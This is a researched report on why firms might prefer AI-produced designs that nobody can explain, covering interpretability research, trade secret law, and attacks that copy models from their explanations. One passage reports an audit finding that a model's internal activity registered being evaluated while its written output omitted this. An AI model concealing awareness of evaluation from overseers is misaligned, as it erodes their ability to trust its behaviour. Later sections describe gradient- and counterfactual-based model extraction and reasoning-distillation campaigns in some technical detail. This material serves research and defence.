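# Commercial incentives to keep AI-produced designs unexplainable

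## What it means for a firm to prefer a design nobody can explain

AI systems now produce chip layouts, drug molecules and financial models that work for reasons nobody has found. Researchers at Princeton used AI to design wireless chips that perform well although their layouts look almost random even to engineers. In this report, an unexplainable design is an AI output that passes its tests even though nobody, including its maker, can say why it works or why the AI chose it.

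Firms may sell unexplainable designs only because the designs are good and no explanation is available. But a firm might also be better off without an explanation. If none exists, rivals cannot steal it, a court cannot order the firm to hand it over, and nobody can later use it to show that the firm knew about a flaw. Whether incentives like these lead firms to prefer such designs is a question about trade secrets, competition and liability. Answering it first requires distinguishing the different situations that "nobody can explain it" can describe.

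An explanation of an AI-produced design may cover why the design works, such as how an arrangement of metal lets one frequency through and blocks another, or which pocket of a protein a molecule sits in. It may instead cover why the model chose that design out of the enormous number it could have produced. Either can be known without the other. A laboratory that images a molecule bound to its target may learn exactly why the drug works without learning why the model proposed it. Tracing the model's computation might show that it favoured a layout because it resembled high-scoring layouts in the training data, which would teach an engineer nothing about electromagnetism. In lending and trading the two explanations nearly merge, because the model is itself the product. People who ask for an explanation often want only one kind, as when a rival hoping to copy a chip wants to know how the chip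 works, or a borrower refused by a bank wants to know why the model turned them down.

Some accounts of a model's output only look like explanations. A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after the output, such as a ranking of the inputs that mattered most. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using then-standard statistics, the researchers found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional scenes. The paper argues that interpretability, the effort to understand how models reach their outputs, has the same problem, because several common methods, including input rankings, can yield plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A firm can therefore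 have many charts about its model and still be selling a design nobody can explain.

Outsiders can mistake two other kinds of design for an unexplainable one. The firm may have an explanation and withhold it, or the design may be complex enough that nobody understands it yet, though an expert could work it out given some months and a budget. The legal scholar Charlotte Tschider, in *Beyond the "Black Box"* (2021), uses "dynamic inscrutability" to distinguish algorithms that even their creators cannot follow from those that are opaque because an organisation decides not to share the details. In her account, such an algorithm is inscrutable because its logic may run through hundreds or thousands of layers of calculation, and dynamic because it keeps learning, so an explanation of the present version may not fit a decision made an hour ago.

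The inscrutable half of this idea is the useful one for chips and molecules, because a finished chip does not keep learning and the firm can store the version of the model that produced it. Tschider concedes in a footnote that developers can "lock" a model before release, though she says this is neither typical nor the most accurate way to run one. She objects that storing every old version would be impracticable and inefficient, which is a concern about cost. A firm that lets its model keep changing and saves no copies has chosen a procedure that makes the explanation unavailable.

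A firm prefers an unexplainable design if it would rather have no explanation and would turn one down even if it were free. Suppose a customer asks a chip company why its AI-designed filter works, and the company answers that it can't say. The company may have this preference, but it could give the same answer for other reasons. Perhaps no existing method can explain the filter, or the company could find out but won't pay for a year of engineering time. In both cases, the company merely tolerates the lack of an explanation. It may also know why the filter works and be hiding it, in which case the design isn't unexplainable.

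Companies move between these positions. For example, a company that could not explain its filter may decline to pay for an explanation once a new tool makes one affordable. People within a company may also disagree. Its engineers may want to know why the filter works so that they can design the next one in fewer attempts, while its lawyers may prefer that nobody put the explanation in writing.

### What researchers can explain today

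Whether a firm is being honest when it says it cannot explain a design depends on the state of the research, most of which concerns AI models rather than the things they design. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a change of course at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His team's long-term aim was to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has turned towards work that should help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet think they are reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda,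 Engels and colleagues, 2025) had announced a similar turn at Google DeepMind a year earlier, away from trying to take whole networks apart.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a language model's internal activity into text. The method starts with two copies of the model. One turns a snapshot of the activity, a long list of numbers, into a passage of text, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers come close to the originals, so the text has to carry some information about what was happening inside the model. Training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by independent methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool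 found cases in which the model's internal activity reflected that it was being evaluated but its written output did not mention it.

The easiest way to get an explanation, reading the reasoning a model writes down, may be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Some people in the field are more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons in even very large models. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of one open language model that about 90% of the units he counted have one main job and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Knowing what each part responds to is not enough to explain why the whole network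 gave a particular answer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also found that single neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

All of this work is on language and image models, and it may or may not carry over to a network that lays out circuits. Even a complete understanding of that network might not explain why the circuit works. A chip or drug company can therefore still believably say that it cannot fully explain a design, but that is a less believable reason for not having looked at all.

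### How to tell a preference from an excuse

The most direct test of whether a firm prefers an unexplained design is to offer it a free explanation that nobody else will see. A firm that lacks an explanation only because one is hard or expensive to get will accept. Economists call refusing active information avoidance, a term that Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, apply only after ruling out cost as the reason. A patient who skips an expensive medical test may be saving money, or may not want to know the result and be using the cost as a pretext. A firm may likewise cite the cost of an explanation it doesn't want.

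The Harvard economist Alex Chan came close to running this test on people. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants played loan officers for a private US lender and handled real loans of $10,000. According to *Explanations on Mute*, a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, each officer chose between two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. About 80% of the officers chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them when offered one.

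Officers who earned more when borrowers repaid were more eager than the others to see the ratings and more likely to avoid the explanations. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than officers whose pay was neutral. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones. Reading the explanations could have lowered these officers' pay, because participants who learned that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. Chan calls the pattern "consistent with willful ignorance".

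This is good evidence that people with money at stake will turn down a free explanation. It is weaker evidence about firms, because the officers were individuals who had a conscience to protect and did not risk being sued, and because the bonus accounts for only about 10 percentage points of a much larger refusal rate.

Refusing an explanation can also be a mistake. In a second experiment, Chan asked participants what they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in employment had caused an AI's high-risk rating. They were then told, for free, that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because a rating based on the gap would now be suspect. Yet participants' offers fell by 25.6%, and rose (by 23.7%) only when they were explicitly guided through the logic. A firm that turns down an explanation may likewise have underestimated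 its value. The loan experiment does point to a real preference, because refusals increased when the explanation threatened somebody's income.

Another test is whether a firm pays to make its design harder to understand. Laziness cannot explain such spending, so in that respect it is better evidence than a refusal, but it is easy to misread. A chipmaker that adds dummy circuitry to confuse anyone who opens the package still has the true diagram, so it is keeping an explanation secret. Its spending would show a preference for an unexplainable design only in the much odder case where it left the firm's own engineers unable to understand the design too.

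A firm could also show this preference by picking an opaque model over an interpretable one that performs equally well. But two models with the same accuracy may differ in what they cost to build or maintain, and a firm that never searched for an interpretable model has not rejected one. If a firm had both and chose the opaque one, the choice shows a preference but not the reason for it. The firm may have feared that customers would copy the simpler model, or it may not have wanted to see what that model would reveal.

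Some firms seem to want explanations. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But a company that sells one molecule may have less use for an explanation than a company that sells general-purpose models and has to find out why they misbehave.

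### Why a private explanation should not hurt

There is a general reason to doubt that any sensible firm would refuse a free explanation. It runs as follows.

1. A firm that has an explanation can keep it to itself.
2. It can also ignore the explanation and do exactly what it would have done without it.
3. So if the firm's profit depends only on what it does, having the explanation cannot leave it worse off on average.
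4. Having the explanation can therefore hurt only if it leaks, if somebody with legal power demands it, or if the firm's knowledge itself raises its liability.
5. A firm that would rather have no explanation must expect one of those three things to cost it more than the explanation is worth.

Step 3 is a standard result about the value of information. Write *a* for the firm's action, *s* for what the explanation shows and *u(a)* for the profit. Then

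E[ max over *a* of E(*u(a)* | *s*) ] ≥ max over *a* of E(*u(a)*).

On the left, the firm learns *s* before choosing its best action, while on the right it must choose without knowing *s*. The left side cannot be smaller, because a firm that knows *s* can still choose the action it would have chosen without knowing it.

Step 2 is the most worrying. People find it hard to ignore what they have learned, and Golman and colleagues review evidence that people avoid information even when it is useful, free and of no strategic consequence, because knowing it matters to them directly. A manager may likewise avoid an explanation for reasons that no shareholder would share. That would not show that ignorance helps the firm protect trade secrets, compete with rivals or fare better in court. Chan's study of loan officers does suggest a commercial reason to withhold explanations. Officers who saw how the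 AI treated some borrowers were more willing to override it, so a lender that cared only about repayment might earn more by withholding explanations from its staff.

Liability can undermine the argument even when nobody outside the firm learns anything, as an invented example shows. A company can sell an AI-designed part for a profit of 100. The part has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden flaw that would do 400 of damage to users, and an explanation would reveal the flaw. If the company must pay for the damage whatever it knew, selling without the explanation earns 100 − 40 = 60 on average. With the explanation, the company sells the part only if it is sound, which earns 90 on average, so the explanation is worth 30. Now suppose the company must pay only if it knew about the flaw. Selling without the explanation earns the full 100, while the informed company still averages 90, because it must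 withhold a flawed part or pay for the harm. The explanation now costs the company 10. With these numbers, ignorance is more profitable only if the uninformed company escapes more than three quarters of the damages.

Leaks and legal demands harm a firm through what other people learn, so for these risks a design with no explanation should be compared with one whose explanation is kept secret. If a firm could keep secrets perfectly, a secret explanation would be at least as good as none, since the firm could still use it to fix faults and plan the next product. An unexplainable design has an advantage only to the extent that secrets get out, whether through a departing employee, a thief, a close study of the product or a judge's order. That advantage depends largely on how well the law protects trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its holder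 takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The better that protection works, the less a firm gains from never having had the explanation.

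## Whether trade secret law rewards unexplainable designs

American trade secret law protects an unexplainable design about as well as one its owner understands, but gives no extra protection for the lack of an explanation. The main gap in protection is knowledge that employees may lawfully take to their next job. A firm that never understood its own product could gain a little there, since its employees would have less knowledge to take.

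### What counts as a trade secret

Every state except New York has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and in 2016 Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which has much the same requirements. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers nearly any business, scientific or engineering information that meets three tests. Others who could profit from the information must not generally know it or be able to find it out easily by proper means. It must have economic value because they don't know it. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

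None of these tests requires the owner to understand the information. If a company keeps a neural network's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its outputs) on its own servers, they are secret, and they are valuable because a rival with a copy could run the model without paying to train it. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy’s Information Paradox*, say that computer security, passwords and confidentiality agreements are often enough to count as reasonable measures, and that the secret's value need only be more than trivial.

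An AI-produced chip layout or molecule can qualify in the same way while it stays in the laboratory. Once the company sells the product, protection depends on how hard the design is to work out. Competitors may legally reverse engineer the product, which means studying a lawfully obtained copy to learn how it is made or works, and they may also arrive at the same design independently. A rival that buys a chip, opens it and copies the layout has not broken trade secret law, though a patent or some other right might stop it. The rival can copy the layout without knowing why it works, and would need the explanation only to change the design.

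If a company found out why its AI-designed chip works, the explanation could itself be a trade secret. An explanation that nobody has isn't information, so nobody can own or license it. A company that understands its design can therefore protect the explanation as well as the design. A company that doesn't understand its design avoids the cost of guarding an explanation, but this saves little when passwords and confidentiality agreements are enough.

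The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) similarly requires that information be secret, that it have commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The secret can lie in the "precise configuration and assembly" of components, which suits a model because the individual weights are ordinary numbers and only their arrangement has value. The directive also treats it as lawful to discover the information independently or to study or disassemble a product.

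### Whether an owner must be able to describe its secret

The US definition of a trade secret covers information in any form, however it is stored, so a file that no person can interpret fits the words of the statute. The nearest decided case is *Pioneer Hi-bred International v. Holden Foundation Seeds, Inc* (1994), in which the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld an award of about $46.7 million to Pioneer, a seed company, against a competitor that had bred popular parent lines from Pioneer's corn. The secret was the seed's genetic make-up, which Pioneer guarded by leaving its fields unlabelled, putting codes on its seed bags and binding its growers by contract. Nobody had sequenced the corn genome at the time, so Pioneer could not have written its secret down, let alone explained how it produced a better crop.

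Pioneer didn't need to. Court-supervised experts compared enzymes and proteins from the two companies' seeds and grew the lines over three seasons. No single test could prove parentage, but together they made it look very unlikely that Holden's lines came, as it claimed, from an internal line it had since thrown away. One of Pioneer's experts put the chance that Holden had developed that line independently at about one in a trillion.

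Pioneer Hi-Bred v. Holden Foundation Seeds is a limited precedent for AI. Holden did not dispute on appeal that genetic information could be a trade secret, so the Eighth Circuit assumed the point without deciding it. No judge in the case considered whether the same reasoning would apply to AI model weights. Still, Pioneer won even though it could not put its secret into words and could only give it to an expert for testing.

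A company that sues must also identify what it says was stolen, and courts disagree about when. California's state law requires the claimant to do so with "reasonable particularity" before it can obtain evidence from the other side. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in a dispute between two DNA sequencing companies that the federal statute doesn't require this so early. According to Cooley's *Impact of Ninth Circuit’s Recent Decision in Federal Trade Secret Cases* (2025), whether the claimant has identified the secret well enough is usually decided at trial or when a judge considers whether a trial is needed. The claimant must eventually distinguish its secret from general knowledge in the trade, according to IPWatchdog's *Beyond State Law* (2025).

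A company that doesn't specifically identify its trade secrets can lose in court. Faegre Drinker's *Eighth Circuit Affirms That Inadequate Trade-Secret Identification Can Foreclose Discovery and Claims* (2026) describes a farm supply company, Wilbur-Ellis, that sued four former employees who had joined a competitor. When ordered to specify its secrets, the company produced six pages of categories such as customer information and market strategy. It never said which files the employees had taken. The courts refused to let it seek evidence from the competitor and then rejected its trade secret claims.

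A company whose weights had been stolen could make a much stronger case, even without understanding them, by showing that the rival's file matched its own number for number. But the law puts a company that doesn't understand its secret at a disadvantage if the rival has taken something less than the file. Suppose a former engineer builds a similar model by similar methods. The company would have to say what its own methods added to common knowledge in the field, and it may be unable to if nobody there knows what makes the model good.

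### Machines as keepers of secrets

In *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas* (2019), the law professor Jeanne Fromer makes the best-developed argument that AI strengthens secrecy. In Roald Dahl's novel, spies among Willy Wonka's workers steal his recipes, so he dismisses everyone and restaffs the factory with Oompa-Loompas, who live inside and never leave. Fromer argues that computers now protect their owners' secrets in the same way.

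A trade secret can in principle last forever, but one author writes that three things limit the protection in practice: rivals discover the secret independently, they reverse engineer the product, or employees take their general knowledge and skill to new jobs. Software used to be exposed to all three. Companies sold it as compiled code, the ones and zeroes that a computer runs, which skilled programmers could turn back into an approximation of the original source code. Cloud software stays on the provider's machines, so customers see only its inputs and outputs.

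Machine learning makes secrets even easier to keep, because few rivals can afford to collect the same training data and the company can keep the model in-house. Fromer notes, however, that researchers had already rebuilt some models by querying them online. Automation removes the remaining source of leaks, workers who leave for competitors, by replacing them with machines. Fromer concludes that trade secret protection for such systems has become excessive, since secrets no longer leak in the ways that used to let other firms compete and improve on the idea.

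All of this would also be true of a machine that its owner understood perfectly. If a lender ran a ten-line scoring formula on its own servers, a borrower would find it as hard to inspect as a neural network. Fromer observes in a footnote that people who build automation by training it on data may have far less skill than the workers it replaces, which is the closest she comes to claiming that nobody understands the machine. She gives this as another reason why less knowledge will move between firms, but she does not say that companies want their engineers to know less.

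Trade secret law might give companies a reason to keep AI-produced designs unexplainable, because of how it treats people who change jobs. An engineer who leaves a chip company may not take the layout of its filter to a rival. But if she has learned that the filter works because two loops of metal cancel an unwanted frequency, the idea may become part of how she thinks about filters, and the law lets employees use their general knowledge and skill. Fromer says that telling such knowledge apart from a protected secret can be extraordinarily hard. One court remarked that a stricter rule would oblige departing employees to give themselves lobotomies. If nobody at the company ever learned why the filter works, no departing employee can take that idea to a rival.

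Recent litigation suggests that this worry is realistic, even for companies whose products are the kind of machine Fromer had in mind. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. In the first round, Courthouse News reported, two former employees had admitted keeping work chats on their own devices and later sharing that information with a third party. The judge thought xAI might have claims against a couple of the employees but found no plausible one against OpenAI. In June 2026 she dismissed an amended version, this time without leave to try again. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported her holding that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The rulings show how difficult it can be to hold a rival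 responsible for what its new employees know, though they don't establish that OpenAI received any secrets.

Most companies probably gain little from leaving a design unexplained. A company can limit the explanation to a few engineers, and a rival that hires one of them still lacks the model and the data. Whether a company gains at all depends partly on the law. Suppose, with invented figures, that an explanation would save a company 10 on its next product but has a 30% chance of leaking to a rival, which would cost the company 50. The expected loss is 15, so the company would rather not have the explanation. If the courts would prevent or fully compensate half of those leaks, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and the explanation becomes worth having.

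Stronger trade secret protection therefore gives companies less reason to stay ignorant of how their designs work. A court once ruled against people who had photographed an unfinished DuPont plant from the air, partly because DuPont would otherwise have had to build a roof over the site to hide it. Fromer warns that companies might likewise spend more on actual secrecy if lawmakers took trade secret protection away from AI systems. Declining to find out how a design works would be one of the cheaper ways to keep it secret.

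### Harmful secrets and the information paradox

Trade secret law can also shield conduct that the public would want to know about. Buccafusco and colleagues imagine a music-streaming service that spends millions of dollars on an algorithm to match songs to listeners' moods. The service might never build it if a departing employee could freely take it to a competitor, so protection seems useful. But the same algorithm might favour songs that earn musicians lower royalties, or discriminate against independent artists or racial minorities. Outsiders would have to study the algorithm to find out, and if they did so widely enough, it would no longer qualify as a trade secret.

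Buccafusco and colleagues call this trade secrecy's information paradox, after a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer can't tell what information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has no need to pay.

Buccafusco and colleagues doubt that better legal tests would help. Patent law can use novelty as a rough guide to whether a patent will benefit society, because a patent on something that already exists only raises prices. The tests for a trade secret show only that secrecy is worth something to the firm, and a biased algorithm passes them as easily as a fair one. Fees would fail to screen out harmful secrets for a similar reason. If a patent costs $30,000, an inventor who expects to earn $20,000 from it won't apply, and society probably loses little. But harmful secrets tend to be worth a great deal to their owners, sometimes because of the harm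 they hide, so a fee would deter them no more than it deters useful ones. A judge or agency could examine each secret in private, but that might take experts months or years. Buccafusco and colleagues settle for limits tailored to particular subjects.

Their argument assumes that somebody who studies the algorithm carefully can learn whether it does harm. If the algorithm is unexplainable, even the service may not know. Access would still help, because outsiders could run the algorithm on thousands of songs and compare the royalties without learning why it produced those results. The paradox gives a firm a reason to keep people away from its algorithm, whether or not the firm understands it.

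The court cases in this literature also concern withheld explanations. *The Weaponization of Trade Secret Law* (Lena Chan, 2024) describes the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin court sentenced him to six years' confinement after considering three bar charts from COMPAS, a risk-assessment program. Loomis suspected that the program had improperly counted his sex against him, but the state's supreme court treated COMPAS as a trade secret and refused him access. The explanation in this case was secret, because a company refused to reveal its method.

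Lena Chan proposes that algorithms should remain protectable while training data, performance statistics and descriptions of a program's methodology should not. Defendants like Loomis would benefit. But the rule could discourage companies from working out and describing their programs' methods, because any description they wrote would be unprotected, while a company that never worked out the method would have nothing to disclose. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring companies to produce the description rather than only removing its protection.

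### What the evidence on secrecy measures

Buccafusco and colleagues cite a 2012 report on a US National Science Foundation survey in which a diverse group of industries rated trade secrets as important to their businesses more often than any other form of intellectual property. In *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy*, Katyal (2019) argues that courts have widened and narrowed patent and copyright protection for software so often that a cautious developer will rely on secrecy.

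This evidence is about withholding explanations. Programmers write source code to be readable, so a company that keeps its code secret generally has the explanation that outsiders lack. A survey on whether trade secrets matter cannot distinguish that company from one that doesn't understand its own model. Glaeser's 2018 study of corporate disclosure after states strengthened trade secret law has the same limitation, since a company can disclose less while understanding just as much. A better test would track what companies spend on understanding their own models before and after such a change. If fear of leaks is limiting that spending, it should rise when protection improves.

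### What a firm loses by not understanding its secret

A secret design is harder to build on when nobody understands it. Fromer points out that even ordinary owners overlook valuable uses of their secrets that outsiders would notice, and an owner who doesn't know why a design works is likely to overlook more. She also cites a historical study in which the average head start of the first firm in a market fell from 33 years at the beginning of the twentieth century to 3.4 years in its second half. A company with a short lead needs its next product soon, and if it can't explain why its current design works, it may have to search for that product from scratch.

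The effect on licensing is mixed. A seller can let a customer test an unexplained chip's performance without revealing any reasoning, so Arrow's problem may be milder for a finished part. But a customer that wants to adapt the chip to another frequency needs to buy know-how, which the seller doesn't have.

The Eighth Circuit reasoned in the corn case that a court can more readily infer wrongdoing when a secret is so unusual that nobody would be likely to duplicate it honestly, and that altering the secret slightly does not excuse the copier. A strange AI-designed chip layout could be just as distinctive. But Pioneer's experts could rely on well-understood rules of inheritance to trace one line of corn to another. If a rival's chip were similar but not identical to the original, an expert would have to distinguish similarities that pointed to copying from those any competent AI would have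 produced because the physics required them. To do that, the expert would need to know at least part of why the design works.

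## How explanations can leak a product to competitors

Explanations can reach a rival through a departing employee, but a firm may also disclose them by publishing them or attaching them to the answers it sells. Some kinds of explanation let an outsider rebuild a model, or a close copy of it, from very few answers. Researchers call this model extraction. It gives firms a reason to withhold explanations, but it is much less clear whether it also gives them a reason to prefer having none.

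### Why one explanation can be worth many answers

A competitor that can't access a model on its owner's servers can still open an account, send inputs of its choosing and record the outputs. Each output rules out models that would have answered differently. With enough outputs, the competitor can build a model that gives the same answers, without knowing why they are right. An explanation speeds this up because it also describes how the model would have answered inputs the competitor never sent.

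The simplest case is a linear score. Imagine a lender that multiplies each of 20 facts about an applicant by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant:

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀

A competitor has to find 21 numbers, the 20 weights and the constant *b*. If it sees only scores, it can start by submitting an imaginary applicant whose inputs are all zero. That applicant's score is the constant. It then submits 20 more applicants, each with a different input set to 1 and the rest at zero. If the first applicant scored 300 and the next scores 312, the first weight is 12. Each score gives one equation, so finding all 21 numbers takes 21 queries.

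If a model's score is a weighted sum of 20 inputs plus a constant, an explanation of how much the score would change if each input rose by one reveals all 20 weights. A competitor can then work out the constant from the score itself, so it can copy the whole model with one query.

The list of these rates of change is called the gradient, and many methods for explaining image classifiers are based on it. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proves that a simple kind of neural network can also be reconstructed from its gradients. The network has a layer of *h* hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs.

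As the inputs change, units switch on and off. Between switches the network is linear, so its gradient stays the same. When a unit switches, the gradient jumps by that unit's weights, scaled by how much the unit contributes to the output. The attack follows a random line through the space of possible inputs and finds each jump by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The difference between the gradients on either side of a jump gives one unit's weights, except for their sign. The attack then finds the signs by solving a final set of equations.

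With gradients, the number of queries grows in proportion to *h* log *h*, where *h* is the number of hidden units, regardless of the number of inputs. Without gradients, it would grow at least in proportion to *h* times the number of inputs. For a network with 50 hidden units and 1,000 inputs, gradients reduce the number of queries from 50,000 to a few hundred, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and requires that no unit's weights be a combination of the other units' weights.

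Milli and colleagues tested larger networks by experiment, training copies of image classifiers with and without access to gradients. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without them. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, made almost no difference. But gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold for two bigger networks, and they helped very little when the researchers tried to copy one of those networks using the other's design. This kind of explanation is therefore a greater risk for a firm with a small, simple model than for a firm with a large one.

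### Explanations that tell people what to change

Most rejected loan applicants would rather know what would have changed the decision, such as an income $4,000 higher, than see a list of gradients. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and it usually describes the smallest change that would reverse the outcome. It can help a competitor copy the lender's model because it marks a point on the boundary between approval and rejection.

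*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single counterfactual can be enough to copy a linear model that answers only yes or no. If the lender defines the smallest change by straight-line distance, the suggested change meets the model's flat boundary at a right angle. Its direction gives the relative size of the weights, and the point where it lands gives the cut-off. If the lender instead adds up the changes to each input, the smallest change usually alters only one input and so reveals less. Copying a model with 20 inputs then takes up to 21 counterfactuals. Adding a safety margin, so that a small slip doesn't undo the borrower's improvement, roughly doubles the number of queries. These results assume that the lender always returns the exact smallest change and that a competitor can ask about any combination of inputs.

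Models that aren't linear can leak too. A decision tree sorts cases by comparing one input after another with a threshold, and a random forest combines many trees. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack that starts by querying the centre of the space of possible cases. The nearest case that gets a different answer reveals a threshold. The attack splits the space at that threshold and repeats the step in each piece. It stops when a piece contains no case with a different answer, because every case in that piece must then get the same answer. The resulting copy agrees with the original on every possible case.

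On decision trees, this attack took orders of magnitude fewer queries than the only earlier method that guaranteed an exact copy. In the worst case, though, the number of queries grows like (*n*/*p*)^*p* for *n* thresholds spread over *p* inputs, which comes to 1,000 for 30 thresholds on 3 inputs and a million for 60 thresholds on 6. The attack also needs a service that will find the nearest reversal inside any region the attacker names. Real services rarely offer that, according to *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

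Attackers need less to make an approximate copy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, reports an attack whose copy agreed with the target about 93% of the time on a standard dataset of people's incomes, after 1,000 queries. The attacker knew how each input was distributed but not how the inputs were related. Giving people several different counterfactuals, so they can choose the easiest change, made copying even easier.

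An explanation that helps customers can also expose a firm's model to competitors. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) studied how people act on explanations, using car insurance as their example. They accept that full disclosure could give an insurer's pricing model to competitors who didn't pay to develop it, and they look for partial explanations that would still serve customers. Popular methods that rank or approximate the effect of each input can lead a customer to spend money on a change that isn't worth it. In their model, a recommendation that names a change and the resulting price avoids this problem. But counterfactuals are recommendations of this kind, and an exact one can reveal a linear model in a single query. An insurer could reveal less by recommending changes well past the decision boundary, but customers would then have to do more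 than necessary.

Other explanations seem to leak almost nothing. Magara and colleagues re-examined a published attack that uses two popular post-hoc tools, LIME and SHAP, to copy models trained on tables of data. Both tools rank inputs by how much they mattered to a decision, and the attack varies the top-ranked inputs first. Across six datasets, choosing inputs at random worked about as well. LIME also reports the range each input fell into, and using the edges of those ranges raised the copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points. But by default the edges are quartiles of background data, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them without LIME's explanations.

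Magara and colleagues then built an attack that used no explanations, and on models with continuous inputs it beat the original attack by 7 percentage points. They gave the attacker some realistic data, the model's output probabilities and the type of model to imitate, and tested only the two tools' standard settings, so the finding may not hold for large neural networks. The result is consistent with Méloux and colleagues' finding that input rankings reveal little about a model, which would leave an attacker little to gain from them.

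Refusing to release such rankings therefore does little to protect a lender from being copied, though refusing to release exact counterfactuals may protect its entire model. Either kind of explanation creates a risk only when the lender releases it.

### Hidden reasoning in language models

The clearest documented case of a company withholding an explanation for competitive reasons involves language models. Many of these models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. A chain of thought is an imperfect explanation, since it may leave out things that affected the answer, but it is often the best one available. It is also useful for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, because the model being trained can learn more from worked steps than from the answer alone. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue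 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes chains of thought as a prime target for this reason.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, it showed users a summary written by the model instead of the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) listed competitive advantage, user experience and the ability to monitor the model for signs of misbehaviour as reasons. OpenAI wanted the model to express its thoughts freely, which meant not training them to be presentable, and it did not want to show users the result. The developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training on the reasoning. He was unhappy with the decision because he needed to understand the models he built on.

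Competition from DeepSeek soon pushed OpenAI to show more of its models' reasoning. In early 2025 the Chinese company released R1, which showed all of its reasoning. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that OpenAI then began showing a more detailed version of its own models' reasoning, though still not the raw text. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief product officer, quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model’s thought process* (2025), had said that users wanted to see the reasoning but that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation".

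By 2026 the leading American developers had mostly chosen to withhold their models' reasoning text. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what each company's documentation offered in May. OpenAI returned summaries and the length of the hidden text. Anthropic had settings for the full text or a summary, but its newest models, Fable and Mythos, omitted the reasoning by default. Google let developers view its models' thinking process in one of its consoles.

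These companies say copying is already happening on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning and that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described another attempt that had begun by early July to extract hidden reasoning.

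Both companies have since tightened their defences. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the amount of data harvested by copiers fell by around 90 to 99%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that student models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning text and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong.

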